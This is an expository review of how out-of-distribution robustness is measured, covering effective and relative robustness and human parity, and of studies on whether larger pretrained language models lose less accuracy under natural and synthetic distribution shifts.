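# Scaling and out-of-distribution robustness of pretrained language models

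## Distribution shift and how robustness is measured

The text developers use to train a language model always differs somewhat from the text users later give it. A systematic difference between the two is called a distribution shift, and it usually lowers the model's accuracy. A model that keeps its accuracy is robust to the shift. Robustness is hard to measure because a model can look robust if it is accurate on all data, or if its accuracy is so low to begin with that it has little to lose. The standard way to handle this problem comes from research on image classifiers.

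### Pretraining, fine-tuning and prompting

In pretraining, the first training stage, a model learns to predict text from a large general collection, much of it from the web. Nobody has to label the examples, since the next word of the text is the right answer. A model's scale, meaning its number of parameters (the adjustable weights inside the network), is normally fixed before pretraining begins.

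Fine-tuning means training a pretrained model further on labelled examples of one task, such as film reviews marked positive or negative. Researchers usually then test the model on a random portion of the same dataset. The survey *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) points out that this does not show how well the model performs the same task on other data.

Prompting does not change the model's weights. The user writes the task into the input, either with no worked examples (zero-shot prompting) or with a few (few-shot prompting), and the model continues the text.

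Current assistants combine all of these. Their developers pretrain a model, refine it in several further rounds, and then let users prompt it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), capability gains increasingly come from the later rounds, though more computing power for pretraining still helps. These models therefore have at least two sets of training data, and new data can differ from either.

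### In-distribution and out-of-distribution data

In-distribution (ID) data come from the same source as the data a model was trained or adapted on, while out-of-distribution (OOD) data come from a different source. If a company fine-tunes a model on software reviews from one website to tell satisfied customers from unhappy ones, more software reviews from that website are ID and cosmetics reviews are OOD. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* gives the example of the phrase "it doesn't run", which is a complaint about a program but praise for a mascara.

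A model of moral judgment might be fine-tuned on quarrels posted to an advice forum, with the commenters' verdict on who was in the wrong as the label. New posts from the forum would be ID, but a question about which of two patients should receive a donated kidney would be OOD because the stakes, vocabulary and relevant principles all differ.

The mascara case involves two changes at once, and it helps to pull them apart. Write x for an input and y for its correct label. The joint distribution of the two factors as

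p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x).

If only p(x) changes, the inputs are different but any given input would still get the same label. Statisticians call this covariate shift. If p(y | x) changes, the correct label for the same input changes, which *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* calls label shift (others say concept shift). On questions of value, p(y | x) depends on a labelling standard, the rule or community judgment that decides which answer is correct in a dataset. Two forums may disagree about whether an insult between friends is abusive. A model that applies the first forum's standard to the second will lose accuracy there even if it hasn't misunderstood anything. The survey also notes that when training and test data give the same example contradictory labels, it is unclear what good generalisation would be.

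Examples held out of training can still be ID. In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2025) trained a model to follow a chosen ethical theory and tested it on held-out moral scenarios. They call this an out-of-distribution test, but the training and test scenarios come from the same existing collection of 680 ambiguous dilemmas, so the test scenarios are ID by the source-based definition. Success on them is weaker evidence of robustness than success on dilemmas that someone else wrote for another purpose.

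Web-scale pretraining also makes distribution shift hard to define, because the pretraining data may already contain the test set or text very like it. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) treat this as an open problem in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. For example, a model fine-tuned on film reviews may well have seen thousands of cosmetics reviews in pretraining. If so, a small loss of accuracy on cosmetics reviews is little evidence of how it would handle truly unfamiliar text. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep-learning theory, gives the same warning about benchmarks that resemble pretraining data. It also counts the scoring rule as part of the test distribution, so changing the judge is itself a shift.

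Distribution shift matters for any plan to have a language model judge what people value. Labels exist for familiar cases, such as last year's comments or dilemmas that thousands of people have already argued over. The model's judgment would be most useful where labels are missing, such as for a new kind of abuse, a choice that a new technology creates, or a policy that nobody has tried. An and Du note that no training set can cover every moral scenario. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) describes correct generalisation beyond the training distribution as a central challenge in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. Developers reinforce good behaviour on the cases they have and hope that it carries over to the rest, but accuracy on easy cases is weak evidence that it will. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), which compares models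 with people on allocation problems, reports that models may seem aligned with people in clear cases and diverge sharply from them in contested ones.

### Natural, synthetic and adversarial shifts

A natural distribution shift is a difference between two sets of real data that nobody engineered to cause errors, such as a change to another website, another genre or a later year. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) studied a shift that every deployed assistant encounters. They took English prompts that people sent to OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024, grouped them by month, type of user and place, and built 192 pairs of training and test groups. For each pair, they trained one model on the mismatched group and another, from the same base model, on data that matched the test prompts. GPT-4o then judged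 which model answered the test prompts better. The 81 models trained on mismatched data, which had 7 to 14 billion parameters, lost 73% of these comparisons on average.

That figure is the share of contests lost, not a fall in accuracy, and it averages widely different results. With a shift in time, the mismatched model lost 44% of contests and won 37%, a modest disadvantage. With a shift in user group or place, it lost about 88% and won 1 or 2%. Part of the contrast probably comes from the design, because the two training sets in the comparisons over time share the earlier months. The measured size of the shift does not explain the contrast. On MAUVE, a measure of similarity between two collections of text, the user groups were slightly more alike (0.61) than the time periods (0.54). Random samples of the prompts scored 0.96.

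Researchers create synthetic shifts by modifying existing examples, which lets them know exactly what changed. They might add noise, blur or artificial fog to an image, or introduce typing errors into a passage or reword it. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) applies this method to moral dilemmas, for instance by retelling one from another person's point of view.

Adversarial shifts target a model's errors. One kind is the adversarial example, an input that a search procedure has altered until the model gets it wrong. Another is the adversarially filtered test set, which keeps the examples that chosen models get wrong. The examples in a filtered set may all be natural, but the selection is artificial and affects the results. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, examined ImageNet-A,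 a set of photographs that an image classifier called ResNet-50 had misclassified. Models weaker than ResNet-50 scored near chance on it. Among stronger models, each additional percentage point on the ordinary test set came with at least eight points on ImageNet-A. They also describe a similar case from language research. When a filtered test of common-sense inference called Swag appeared, the best model scored 59% and a human expert 85%. Two months later a new model, BERT, scored 86%. A low score on a filtered set may therefore show little more than that a model resembles the ones used for filtering.

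Robustness to one kind of shift is weak evidence of robustness to another. For models outside the standard group, Taori and colleagues correlated robustness to synthetic changes with robustness on ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs collected to replicate the original ImageNet test set. The correlation was 0.24 for corruptions such as noise and blur, and -0.05 for adversarial attacks. These results are for image models, but they are a good reason not to assume that a language model's performance on text with typing errors predicts its performance on text from a new website.

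### Why two obvious measures mislead

The simplest measure of robustness is OOD accuracy, but it also tends to rise when a model gets better in general. Taori and colleagues found that a new network architecture often raised accuracy on shifted images by about as much as its higher accuracy on ordinary images would predict. The improvement was useful but not specific to the shift.

The next candidate is the gap, a model's ID accuracy minus its OOD accuracy. This crudely controls for general ability, but it has the opposite flaw of making some weak models look robust. A program that answers yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin scores about 50% on both test sets, so its gap is about zero. Real models can show a milder version of this problem. Yu and colleagues give the example of heavy weight decay, a training technique that pulls a network's weights toward zero, which may shrink the gap by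 lowering ID accuracy without improving OOD accuracy.

### Effective and relative robustness

Taori and colleagues proposed comparing each model's OOD accuracy with that expected of an ordinary model with the same ID accuracy. They tested 204 image models in 213 conditions. Of these models, 78 were ordinary, meaning they were trained only on the standard ImageNet training set, with no special measures for robustness. When OOD accuracy was plotted against ID accuracy, the ordinary models fell close to a line, with an r² of 1.00 after rounding on ImageNetV2 and 0.95 on ObjectNet, another test set.

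The line is straight only after a change of scale. The logit of an accuracy p is log(p/(1 - p)), the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. It stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where each point is harder to win. Going from 50% to 55% is a step of 0.20 in logits, while going from 90% to 95%, which halves the errors, is a step of 0.75. In the notation of Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, the baseline line is

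β(x) = expit(w · logit(x) + b),

where x is ID accuracy, expit is the inverse of logit, and an ordinary regression on the baseline models supplies the slope w and the intercept b. The effective robustness of a model f is its distance above or below the line, in percentage points of accuracy:

ρ(f) = acc_OOD(f) - β(acc_ID(f)).

An ordinary model has a ρ near zero. A positive ρ means the model does better on the new data than expected from its ID accuracy.

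Taori and colleagues use the scores of two models to show why raw accuracy misleads. Model A scores 80% on ID data and 75% on OOD data, and model B scores 90% and 76%. Suppose, for illustration, that the line for this pair of test sets is logit β(x) = logit(x) - 0.6. Subtracting 0.6 from a logit multiplies the odds by about 0.55. Model A's ID odds are 4 to 1, so the line predicts OOD odds of about 2.2 to 1, or 68.7% accuracy. Model B's ID odds are 9 to 1, so the line predicts OOD odds of about 4.9 to 1, or 83.2%.

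| Model | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | Gap | OOD accuracy on the line | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 75% | 5 points | 68.7% | +6.3 points |
| B | 90% | 76% | 14 points | 83.2% | -7.2 points |

Model B has higher OOD accuracy than Model A, but B's OOD accuracy is well below the level expected from its ID score, while A's is well above the level expected from its own.

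Someone who has to choose between the two for use on the new data should still take B, if only by a point. For this reason Taori and colleagues pair effective robustness with a second quantity. Let f′ be the model that results from applying some robustness technique to a model f. Its relative robustness is

τ(f′) = acc_OOD(f′) - acc_OOD(f),

the plain change in OOD accuracy. If a technique had turned B into A, effective robustness would have risen by 13.5 points and relative robustness would be -1. Such cases occur. Among variants of ResNet-50, those trained to resist adversarial attacks had an average ρ of +4.3 points on a test of small changes between video frames, and the average τ there was -8.5 points. The technique had cost so much general accuracy that the untreated model was better even on the shifted frames. A useful technique, on this view, needs both quantities to be positive.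 Few of the 204 models managed that, and the main exception to the line was training on larger and more diverse data.

Effective robustness also has weaknesses. It depends on which models define the line, and the room above the line shrinks as accuracy approaches 100%. It also depends on which test set counts as ID, and this choice matters a great deal when models have different training data. Shi and colleagues compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC-15M, a collection of captioned images, using ImageNetV2 as the OOD test. The YFCC models generally appeared more robust when ImageNet was the ID test set, while the ImageNet models mostly did when the ID test set came from YFCC. Models tend to score worse on an ID test set that doesn't match their training data, and a lower ID score reduces the OOD accuracy that the line predicts for them.

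Their remedy is to control for accuracy on two ID test sets at once, one for each training source, so that the line becomes a plane:

β(x, y) = expit(w_x · logit(x) + w_y · logit(y) + b).

In a comparison on small images, this correction cut the average effective robustness of the ImageNet models on one OOD test from 3.9 points to 0.6. Most of their apparent advantage had come from how robustness was measured. The same error can affect comparisons of language models, because the models differ in pretraining data and their developers often do not disclose it.

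### When a fall in accuracy counts against the model

A drop in accuracy on a second test set shows a lack of robustness only if that set is not harder or more poorly labeled than the first. The usual safeguard is human parity, meaning that people do about equally well on both sets. A perfectly robust model should then have almost no accuracy gap between them. Taori and colleagues restricted their natural shifts to test sets whose labels humans had thoroughly reviewed, and they cite an experiment in which people classified ImageNet and ImageNetV2 images with similar accuracy.

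Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, show what the safeguard looks like for text. They started from SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages, and repeated its construction with passages from Wikipedia, the New York Times, Reddit and Amazon reviews. The instructions to crowdworkers, the pay and the later cleaning of the data stayed nearly the same, so that the source of the text was the main thing to vary. They scored more than 100 models by F1, a measure from 0 to 100 of the overlap in words between a model's answer and a reference answer. On the new Wikipedia questions the models' scores differed from the originals by only 1.5 points on average, which indicates that the rebuilt procedure itself did little harm. The other sources gave these average losses:

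| New source | Models' average loss (F1 points) | Humans' average loss (F1 points) |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 3.8 | 0.1 |
| Reddit | 14.0 | 2.9 |
| Amazon reviews | 17.4 | 3.0 |

The researchers themselves provided the human baseline after each practicing on 500 examples, so it represents careful readers more than typical ones. Even so, most of the models' loss on Reddit and Amazon cannot come from harder questions. However, Miller and colleagues note that human scores differ by 10 F1 points between SQuAD and NewsQA, another question-answering dataset, so a model that lost 10 points between those two would have lost no more than people did.

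For judgments of value, the condition is harder to meet, and sometimes harder to define, because the correct answers are themselves human judgments. An and Du chose scenarios on which annotators had disagreed about the better action, and a second group of people would not match the first group's labels very closely on such cases either. If a model's score drops from clear cases to contested ones, some of the drop comes from disagreement among people, and a further part may come from a change in the labelling standard. Without human scores on both test sets, nobody can tell how much of the drop is due to the model.

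### What "larger models are more robust" can mean

The statement that larger models are more robust may mean that they get more answers right on new data (higher OOD accuracy), that they lose fewer points between familiar and new data (a smaller gap), or that they do better on new data than the baseline line predicts from their ID scores (higher effective robustness). People easily confuse these claims, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

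Suppose a small model scores 80% on ID data and a large one 95%, and both lie exactly on the illustrative line. Their OOD accuracies are 68.7% and 91.2%, and their gaps are 11.3 and 3.8 points. The large model has much higher OOD accuracy and a much smaller gap, but both models have an effective robustness of zero. If B in the earlier example were the larger model and A the smaller, the larger model would be better only on OOD accuracy.

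The same separation appears in real scores. On the Amazon questions of Miller and colleagues, the language model XLNet scored 81.7 F1, ahead of a BERT-Large baseline at 80.8. But XLNet had scored 95.1 on SQuAD and BERT-Large 92.7, so XLNet had the larger gap, 13.4 points against 11.9. Across the whole set of models, gaps usually narrowed as SQuAD scores rose. The fitted line for Amazon had a slope of 1.36, meaning that each extra point on SQuAD went with about 1.36 points on Amazon, so the line already predicts a smaller gap for a better model. An older system that scored 77.2 on SQuAD, for example, had a gap of 21.0.

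The right measure depends on the use. Someone choosing a model to moderate a new forum needs OOD accuracy. Someone who has only an ID score and wants to estimate how much accuracy will drop on new data needs the gap between ID and OOD accuracy. Effective robustness measures only whether scale improves OOD accuracy by more than its general effect on accuracy would predict.

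## Whether larger language models lose less accuracy on new data

Pretraining greatly reduces the accuracy that language models lose on new data, but it is much less clear whether adding parameters reduces the loss further. In an early study of both questions, *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) compared thirteen models on seven datasets. They credited pretraining with the improvement, and found that larger versions of two pretrained models lost at least as much accuracy on new data as the smaller versions.

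### What pretraining changed

Five of the thirteen models were pretrained Transformers, the network design behind current language models: BERT Base, BERT Large, RoBERTa, ALBERT and DistilBERT. The rest were older, and the simplest of them was a bag-of-words model, which records the words in a text but not their order. Most of the others used word embeddings, lists of numbers that represent words, from two standard collections, word2vec and GloVe. They combined these by averaging them, with a convolutional network (ConvNet), or with an LSTM, a network that processes a sentence one word at a time.

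Hendrycks and colleagues tested only natural shifts. They split five datasets by the origin of each example, then trained models on one part and tested them on another. They divided Yelp restaurant reviews by cuisine, Amazon reviews by type of product, and ReCoRD, a set of questions about news stories, by publisher (CNN or the Daily Mail). From MNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, they used telephone conversations, face-to-face conversations and letters. From STS-B, where the task is to rate how similar two sentences are in meaning, they used headlines, other news sentences, image captions and video captions. They also used two datasets of film reviews, SST-2, which has short reviews by critics, and IMDb, which has long ones by ordinary viewers, training on each and testing on the other.

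The sharpest contrasts came from the similarity task, where the score is the correlation with human ratings, multiplied by 100. After training on image captions, an LSTM using word2vec scored 75.7 on more image captions and 38.3 on video captions, while RoBERTa scored 94.2 on image captions and 94.3 on video captions. RoBERTa did lose 4.6 points when trained on video captions and tested on image captions, and 15.8 when trained on headlines and tested on the other news sentences. The LSTM lost 68.1 points on that last shift and ended slightly below zero.

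Some of the other shifts were too mild to show much difference between the models. A ConvNet with GloVe embeddings, trained on reviews of American restaurants, lost at most 2.0 points on the other cuisines. On the Amazon reviews, BERT Base lost little accuracy when the reviews changed from men's to women's clothing, but a lot when they changed from baby clothes to music.

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that the diversity of the text and the training objective both contribute to the benefit of pretraining, but they did not test either separately. They reject the explanation that pretrained models are simply more accurate, because gains in accuracy do not reliably narrow the gap. The amount of text cannot be the whole explanation either. BERT's pretraining used roughly 3 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), while GloVe's embeddings came from about 840 billion, and the GloVe models were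 far less robust.

### BERT Base against BERT Large

BERT Large has about 340 million parameters and BERT Base about 110 million. The table gives each model's OOD score on some of the shifts, with the change from its ID score in brackets.

| Training data → test data | BERT Base | BERT Large |
|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews → long ones | 87.5 (-4.4) | 88.3 (-5.3) |
| Long film reviews → short ones | 87.6 (-4.3) | 88.6 (-4.3) |
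| CNN → Daily Mail | 46.7 (-6.6) | 59.8 (-7.4) |
| Daily Mail → CNN | 51.8 (+3.6) | 65.5 (+4.3) |
| Image captions → video captions | 89.5 (-2.3) | 90.5 (-2.3) |
| Headlines → other news sentences | 69.9 (-17.1) | 63.6 (-24.7) |
| Telephone → face-to-face | 80.8 (-0.7) | 83.2 (-0.8) |

Excluding the Yelp and Amazon reviews, there were ten such pairings, and the larger model had the higher OOD score in eight. In eight pairings, both models scored lower on OOD data than on in-distribution data. The larger model's score dropped more in six of these and by the same amount in two. In these pairings, the first of the three claims about size, that larger models have higher OOD accuracy, mostly held, but the second, that they have a smaller gap, did not.

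The raw gaps in the two rows for news stories may partly reflect how hard each test set is. Models trained on the Daily Mail did better on CNN than on the Daily Mail, which suggests that the CNN questions are easier. Averaging the gaps in the two rows cancels most of that difference and leaves both sizes of BERT with a loss of about 1.5 points.

Hendrycks and colleagues found the same pattern in ALBERT, and they contrast it with computer vision, where several earlier studies had found smaller gaps in larger models. They did not fit a baseline line, so their results do not directly measure effective robustness. On a typical line, a more accurate model should lose fewer points. BERT Large scored higher on familiar data but lost just as much, which is, if anything, slightly unfavourable to it. However, this comparison covers only a threefold range of model size, which is narrow by later standards.

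In some cases, a smaller model lost more accuracy on new data. DistilBERT is a compressed BERT made by distillation, which trains a small network to reproduce a larger one's outputs. It lost 10.2 points going from CNN to the Daily Mail, while BERT Base lost 6.6. Going from telephone conversations to letters, DistilBERT lost 1.9 points and BERT Base gained 0.9. On restaurant reviews, however, DistilBERT was as robust as any model. After training on reviews of American restaurants, it scored about 2 points higher on each of the other cuisines. Because distillation changes both a model's training and its size, these losses cannot be attributed to size. They are still a good reason to test a compressed model on new data before replacing the original with it.

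### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

A model that cannot answer an unfamiliar input correctly might at least recognise it as unfamiliar and pass it to a person. Hendrycks and colleagues tested this with the models' own confidence. A classifier assigns a probability p(y | x) to each possible label y, and they used

anomaly score = -max p(y | x),

so that an input counts as more suspicious the lower the probability of the model's favourite label. They trained classifiers on SST-2 and then mixed its test reviews with text from five other datasets, including newsgroup posts and image captions. The threshold was set to catch 95% of the foreign text, and the measure was how many ordinary film reviews it flagged by mistake. Random guessing would flag 95% of them.

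The older models often did little better than that. On average, the word2vec LSTM flagged 92.2% of ordinary reviews and the bag-of-words model 88.4%. When the unfamiliar text was newsgroup posts, the bag-of-words model flagged every ordinary review, because it assigned higher confidence to posts about motorcycles and computer hardware than to film reviews. BERT Base flagged 33.0% and BERT Large 30.5%, so size helped slightly, but even BERT Large would send about three in ten ordinary reviews to a human checker. DistilBERT flagged 42.5%. RoBERTa, usually the best at generalising, flagged 43.0%, although it was level with both BERTs on a second measure that averages over all thresholds.

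Confidence remains an unreliable guide in newer models. In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied small language models that choose from a fixed list of options and can decline to answer. They set thresholds meant to keep the error rate among answered questions below 10%, then shifted the data. When they used only the probability of the top option, the error rate exceeded 10% in 5 to 15 of 27 tests. When they used a learned score that combined this probability with other signals, such as the margin between the top two options, it exceeded 10% in 3 to 5 tests. The models had at most about 4 billion parameters, so the result does not show how larger ones would do.

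### Later tests of the three claims

Of the three claims, the claim that larger models have higher OOD accuracy has the most support. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) used a model to reword the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks, then tested 34 models on the reworded questions. Scores fell, but the models' ranking stayed fairly stable. Since larger models in a family generally ranked higher (Llama 3.1 averaged 84% with 70 billion parameters and 61% with 8 billion), they would mostly stay ahead on the reworded questions too. But rewording is a synthetic shift, and a stable ranking doesn't show which models lost fewer points.

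The evidence on the gap between ID and OOD accuracy is more mixed. In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) collected 101 pairings of training and test sets from recent research and fine-tuned 19 models on them, from 60 million to 13 billion parameters. On 14 of the pairings with OOD test sets, at least one model scored above 90% on ID data and lost no more than 3% on OOD data. In most of these cases, a small model was enough. Such pairings cannot show a benefit from size, because there is almost no loss to remove. Models lost a lot of accuracy on many other pairings, including nearly all those for checking claims and spotting paraphrases.

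They also ran sets of very simple tests, like those a programmer might write to check that a program basically works. All the models scored above 89% at recognising duplicate questions on the standard test set, but one scored only 51% on the simple tests. Larger models generally did better on the simple tests, but not always. Accuracy on some individual tests fell by 10% from one model size to the next size up, and two newer models with 13 billion parameters did no better than an older one with 11 billion.

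Two studies of natural shift had similar results. In *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models*, Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025) took questions about Wikipedia passages and replaced each passage with other versions from its edit history, keeping only versions that still contained the answer. They sorted the passages by similarity to each model's training data. Eight models with 1 to 13 billion parameters generally did worse as the similarity fell. On one set of yes-or-no questions, a 7-billion-parameter model from the OLMo 2 family scored 71.1% on the most similar passages and 12.5% on the least similar. Scores could fall that far below chance because the researchers had removed every question that the model got right without the passage. People showed no consistent decline, so the less similar passages were not simply harder to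 read.

Wu and colleagues did not isolate the effect of size, because most of their models also differed in training data. Seegmiller and Preum came closer in an experiment on user prompts. Two of their three base models were Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. When the training prompts came from earlier months than the test prompts, the 7B models lost 44.1% of their comparisons with models trained on matching data, and the 14B models lost 45.1%. When the training prompts came from a different group of users, they lost 87.8% and 89.2%. Each comparison was between models of the same size, so the loss rates measure the effect of the mismatch, which doubling the parameters did not reduce.

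The third claim, that larger models have higher effective robustness, has the least support. Size made no difference to effective robustness among fine-tuned question-answering models. It also doesn't appear to shift the curves that relate a model's loss on one dataset to its loss on another.

Research on images suggests that size alone may do so little partly because larger models also need more data. In 2021, *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Vision Models on Out-of-Distribution Generalization* reported that larger models and larger datasets had to be used together to improve OOD accuracy. Djolonga (2021) likewise found that image classifiers became more robust when both the model and the training set grew. Naganuma et al. tested 100 vision models in *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization and Calibration* and found that larger models and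 larger pretraining sets gave higher OOD accuracy, as well as confidence that better matched how often the models were right. BERT Large is a larger model than BERT Base but did not have more pretraining data. RoBERTa, which is close to BERT Large in size but had more pretraining data, lost less accuracy on both film-review shifts. That fits the vision finding, though the 2020 study did not vary size and data independently.

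### Two stress tests from 2026

Newer experiments cover a wider range of model sizes, but their shifts are synthetic. A language model normally continues a text with the most probable next token. *Decoding-Level Taboo* (Kamijo, Rottenstreich and colleagues, 2026) blocked that token whenever it would begin a new word, so the model had to use the second most probable one. Harsher versions blocked the top two, four or eight tokens.

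They measured how far this pushed a model off course by

ΔS = log₂ P(preferred token) - log₂ P(forced token),

where both probabilities come from the model before any blocking. If the preferred token had a probability of 0.8 and the forced one 0.1, the disturbance is 3 bits. The main result is retention, the share of problems a model normally solves that it still solves under the taboo.

On grade-school mathematics with one token blocked, retention in the Qwen2.5 models mostly rose with size. In base models, which have only been pretrained, it was 6% at 0.5 billion parameters, 23% at 3 billion, 52% at 14 billion and 59% at 32 billion, but only 8% at 7 billion and 39% at 72 billion, the largest size. Retention was generally higher in versions trained to follow instructions, at 6% for 0.5 billion parameters, 48% for 7 billion, 93% for 32 billion and 85% for 72 billion. With 100 problems per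 model, chance could plausibly explain the difference between 93% and 85%, but less easily the one between 59% and 39%.

An advantage of measuring retention is that a model gets no credit for doing badly in the first place. The measure may even be slightly unfair to large models, which have to keep solving harder problems that small ones never solved. Later stages of training also matter. At 7 billion parameters, instruction training raised retention by 40 points, almost as much as base models gained between 0.5 and 14 billion. But instruction training raised the retention of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters only from 14% to 16%, while the 70-billion-parameter version went from 36% to 75%. Size did not help with writing code, where a blocked keyword has no synonym and every model failed almost completely.

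Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, changed how text was split into tokens, the pieces a model processes, without changing the text itself. A program called a tokenizer normally splits a given text the same way every time. The word "time" might be a single token, for example, but the pieces "ti" and "me" also spell it. Ghosh and Jyothi gave models randomly chosen alternative splits in 27 languages. They tested three sizes of Qwen3 on MLQA, a question-answering test, and MGSM, a set of mathematics problems. The last column of the table is approximate because it is the normal score multiplied by the relative loss.

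| Test | Parameters | Normal score | Relative loss | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLQA | 4 billion | 47.6 | 14.65% | 7.0 |
| MLQA | 8 billion | 58.1 | 12.00% | 7.0 |
| MLQA | 14 billion | 65.3 | 10.84% | 7.1 |
| MGSM | 4 billion | 44.3 | 21.09% | 9.3 |
| MGSM | 8 billion | 45.9 | 19.95% | 9.2 |
| MGSM | 14 billion | 45.3 | 16.21% | 7.3 |

On MLQA the gap stayed at about 7 points, and the relative loss fell from 14.65% to 10.84% because the larger models started from a higher score. MGSM is better evidence that size helped. All three models had nearly the same normal score, so any baseline that predicts altered-input scores from normal scores would predict nearly the same result for each, but the largest model lost about 2 points less than the smallest. On two multiple-choice tests, the loss also shrank by about a point between 8 and 14 billion parameters. (The 4-billion-parameter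 model often failed to follow the instructions on those tests, so its results mean little.) Model family mattered more than size. Across six tests, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 lost 23.8% on average, while Qwen3 of the same size lost 11.4%.

Both experiments are good at isolating the model's contribution to the drop in accuracy. Retokenized text is the same text to a human reader, so the model is responsible for all of the drop, and the taboo doesn't change the question. But neither experiment changes the topic, genre, writer or labelling standard, so doing well on them is weak evidence of robustness to text from a new website. The same limitation applies to tests that add noise and blur to images.

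### A theorem about capacity

A mathematical argument also suggests that size should help. *Bigger Is Safer* (Zhang, Zhang and Liu, 2026) analysed few-shot prompting in a simplified Transformer with one layer and linear attention, a version of the mechanism that lets each token draw on the others. Each task is a linear regression with hidden weights, in which the model sees N worked examples and must then predict a number from d input features. With ideal pretraining, the model performs ridge regression, which fits the examples while keeping the estimated weights small.

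An adversary may now change the distribution of tasks by a distance of up to ρ. The distance is the Wasserstein distance, roughly how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. If L is the expected error without any change, the worst-case error R satisfies

R(ρ) ≤ L + C₁ · ρ · √(d/m) + C₂ · ρ²/√N + O(1/N).

Here m is the dimension of each attention head, one of the parallel units that make up the attention layer, and C₁ and C₂ do not depend on ρ, m or N. The second term covers a shift in the average task, and the third covers a change in how varied the tasks are. For a fixed amount of extra error, the shift the model can tolerate grows with √m, so quadrupling m doubles it. But the third term does not contain m, so with a fixed number of examples, the bound alone gives this square-root rate only while the second term is larger than the third.

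In this theorem, "capacity" means the width of an attention head, not the number of parameters, and models of quite different sizes often have heads of the same width. The proof also depends on linear attention, whereas ordinary language models use softmax attention and many layers. Zhang and colleagues call this the main obstacle to extending the result.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the pattern holds in practice by giving 21 language models with 0.1 to 7 billion parameters a few labelled examples and reversing some of the labels. A model's safe radius was the largest share of reversed labels at which it stayed above 70% accuracy. In the Qwen2.5 family with eight examples, the safe radius was 0.44 at 0.5 billion parameters, 0.51 at 1.5 billion and 0.59 at 3 billion. The head dimension doubled from 64 to 128 between the 0.5- and 1.5-billion-parameter models, which should have raised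 the safe radius from 0.44 to 0.62 under the square-root rule. With four examples, the safe radius was 0.60 for the 3-billion-parameter model and 0.57 for the 7-billion-parameter one. These two models have the same head dimension, and Zhang and colleagues point out that the smaller one has more layers.

The test is also an imperfect measure of robustness. When half the labels in a two-way task are wrong, the labels carry no information, so a model that is still 70% accurate must be relying on what it learned in pretraining. A model that ignored the examples would look perfectly robust. Across the 21 models, the safe radius had a correlation of 0.90 with accuracy on unaltered examples. The 70% threshold accounts for part of that correlation, since a model that starts below it has no safe radius. Much of the result is therefore evidence for the first claim, that better models also do better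 on altered data.

### Where the measurements stop

The largest model found in a comparison of sizes under natural shift is Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters, in the study by Seegmiller and Preum. The taboo test includes models with up to 72 billion parameters, but its shift is synthetic. No comparison of the frontier models of 2026 by size under natural shift was found.

Recent tests that cover newer models mostly concern familiarity with benchmarks. In *VeRA* (2026), sixteen models answered new variants of problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition whose questions have circulated widely. Their accuracy fell by 14.2 points on average, and every model did worse. On variants of a less familiar problem set, produced by the same procedure, accuracy fell by only about 1 point, so most of the larger fall probably came from the models having seen the original problems. *Benchleaking Is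 Accelerating* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 75.8% on 89 programming tasks and 62.5% on modified versions. Both shifts are artificial, and neither result separates the effect of size from that of training data. A larger model may also have memorised more of a public benchmark, in which case its score on the original questions would exaggerate both its ID accuracy and the gap between its ID and OOD accuracy.

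## How pretraining data sets the relation between familiar and new data

Among models with the same training data, accuracy on familiar data usually predicts accuracy on new data very closely. When the two accuracies are plotted against each other, the models fall near a single line, and larger models tend to be further up the line, not above it. Pretraining on different data can put a model on a different line. For language models, the clearest evidence of this comes from loss, a finer measure than accuracy. The size of the effect depends on which data count as familiar.

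### Accuracy on the line

Classical theory gives little reason to expect a line. Its results take the form

|acc_ID(f) - acc_OOD(f)| ≤ d,

where d is a distance between the two data distributions. If d is large, the bound allows almost any OOD accuracy, so two models that tie on familiar data could end up far apart on new data.

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, checked how often that happens. They trained more than 3,000 models on image tasks, from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks. They scored each model on an ID and an OOD test set and plotted the scores on a probit scale. The probit of p, written Φ⁻¹(p), is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. It rescales accuracy in much the same way as the logit.

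The models fell very close to the lines. For 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, the r² was 0.997 on CIFAR-10.2, a later replication of the test set. It was 0.984 for 162 models that classified satellite images, where the new images came from later years. Changing a model's size, regularisation, training length or number of training examples moved it along the line. Even models trained on 1% of CIFAR-10 stayed on the line.

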